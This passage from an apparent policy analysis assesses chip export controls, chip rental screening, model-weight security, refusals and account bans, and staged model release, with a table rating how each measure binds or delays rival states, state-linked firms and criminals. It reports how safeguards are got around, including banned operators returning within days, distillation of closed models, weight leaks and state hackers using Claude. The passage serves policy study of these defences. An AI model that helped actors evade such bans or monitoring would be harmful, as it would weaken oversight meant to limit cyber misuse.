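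Scarcity may have encouraged some of this efficiency. The House Select Committee on the CCP writes that the constraints "shaped" Chinese developers rather than stopping them, leading companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to prefer models that need less computing power. Graylin (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, likewise describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". If scarcity did encourage efficiency, the controls had an unwelcome side effect, because an efficient open-weight model is also cheaper for a criminal to run. Nobody has shown how far Chinese developers would have pursued efficiency anyway to save money.

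The third view is largely right for small actors. One H200 can run a capable model for one person, and no chip or rental rule in force is designed to prevent that. But hardware controls can affect small actors indirectly, because the best models these actors can download come from Chinese developers.

By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model was 84 days ahead of the best American one in early December 2026. If the controls had stopped every Chinese release, people who rely on downloads would have been about that much further behind, which gives a rough upper limit on this indirect effect. Controls that only slow Chinese developers would have a smaller effect, perhaps a few weeks. The estimate assumes that American developers would have published the same models without Chinese competition, but they might have published less.

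### Which measures affect which actors

In the table below, a measure "binds" if it closes a route for as long as the measure lasts, and "delays" if it makes the route slower or more expensive. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from direct observation or simple arithmetic, "moderate" if it comes from several cases or from the affected companies' own admissions, and "weak" if it comes from forecasts, untested claims or the absence of known failures.

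| Measure | Rival state | Company tied to a rival state | Criminal group or individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking tools and memory | Binds for the most advanced chips: China has no EUV scanners (strong) | Delays: Huawei supplies under 4% of Nvidia's computing power (moderate) | Nothing: they do not make chips (strong) |
| Limits on chip sales | Delays: smuggled chips may have been a third of China's total by 2025 (moderate) | Delays: Alibaba warns of a worsening shortage (moderate) | Nothing: one H200 is enough (strong) |
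| Tracing and location checks | Delays at most: trials succeeded on cooperative sites only (weak) | Delays: serial numbers exposed a diverted rack only after it reached Shanghai (weak) | Nothing: they can rent chips or buy very few (moderate) |
| Screening of renters | Delays at most: a state can use chips at home (weak) | Delays: Tencent expects slower training (moderate) | Nothing: they need far fewer than 758 H100s (strong) |
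| Security for model weights | Delays: no developer has shown that it can stop a top state operation (weak) | Delays: no known theft of a leading closed model, but thieves may leave no trace (weak) | Binds for most, though customers and insiders have leaked weights (moderate) |
| Refusals, monitoring and account bans | Delays: suspected state hackers broke into several organisations using Claude (moderate) | Delays: Anthropic reports 90–99% less distillation, without an outside audit (weak) | Delays: one banned operator was back within days (moderate) |
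| Staged access and delayed release of weights | Delays: Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its restricted models (weak) | Delays: Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and switched to other models (weak) | Delays: an open-weight model first completed one restricted attack after about 111 days (moderate) |

Several "delays" entries could turn out to be "nothing" if the actor has an easy alternative. A company that loses its rented chips may have a stockpile, and a spy banned by one developer may open an account with another. The entries also leave out cases where one measure strengthens another, because each covers a single measure. For example, a company short of chips may depend more on distillation, so losing that too would hurt it more.

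The rental rule should provide better evidence in 2027. If Chinese developers release their next models late, and those that relied most on rented chips are delayed the most, the rule will have had a measurable effect. Comparing companies will be more informative than tracking the overall gap between Chinese and American models. American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same few months, so either change could explain a wider gap at the end of 2027.
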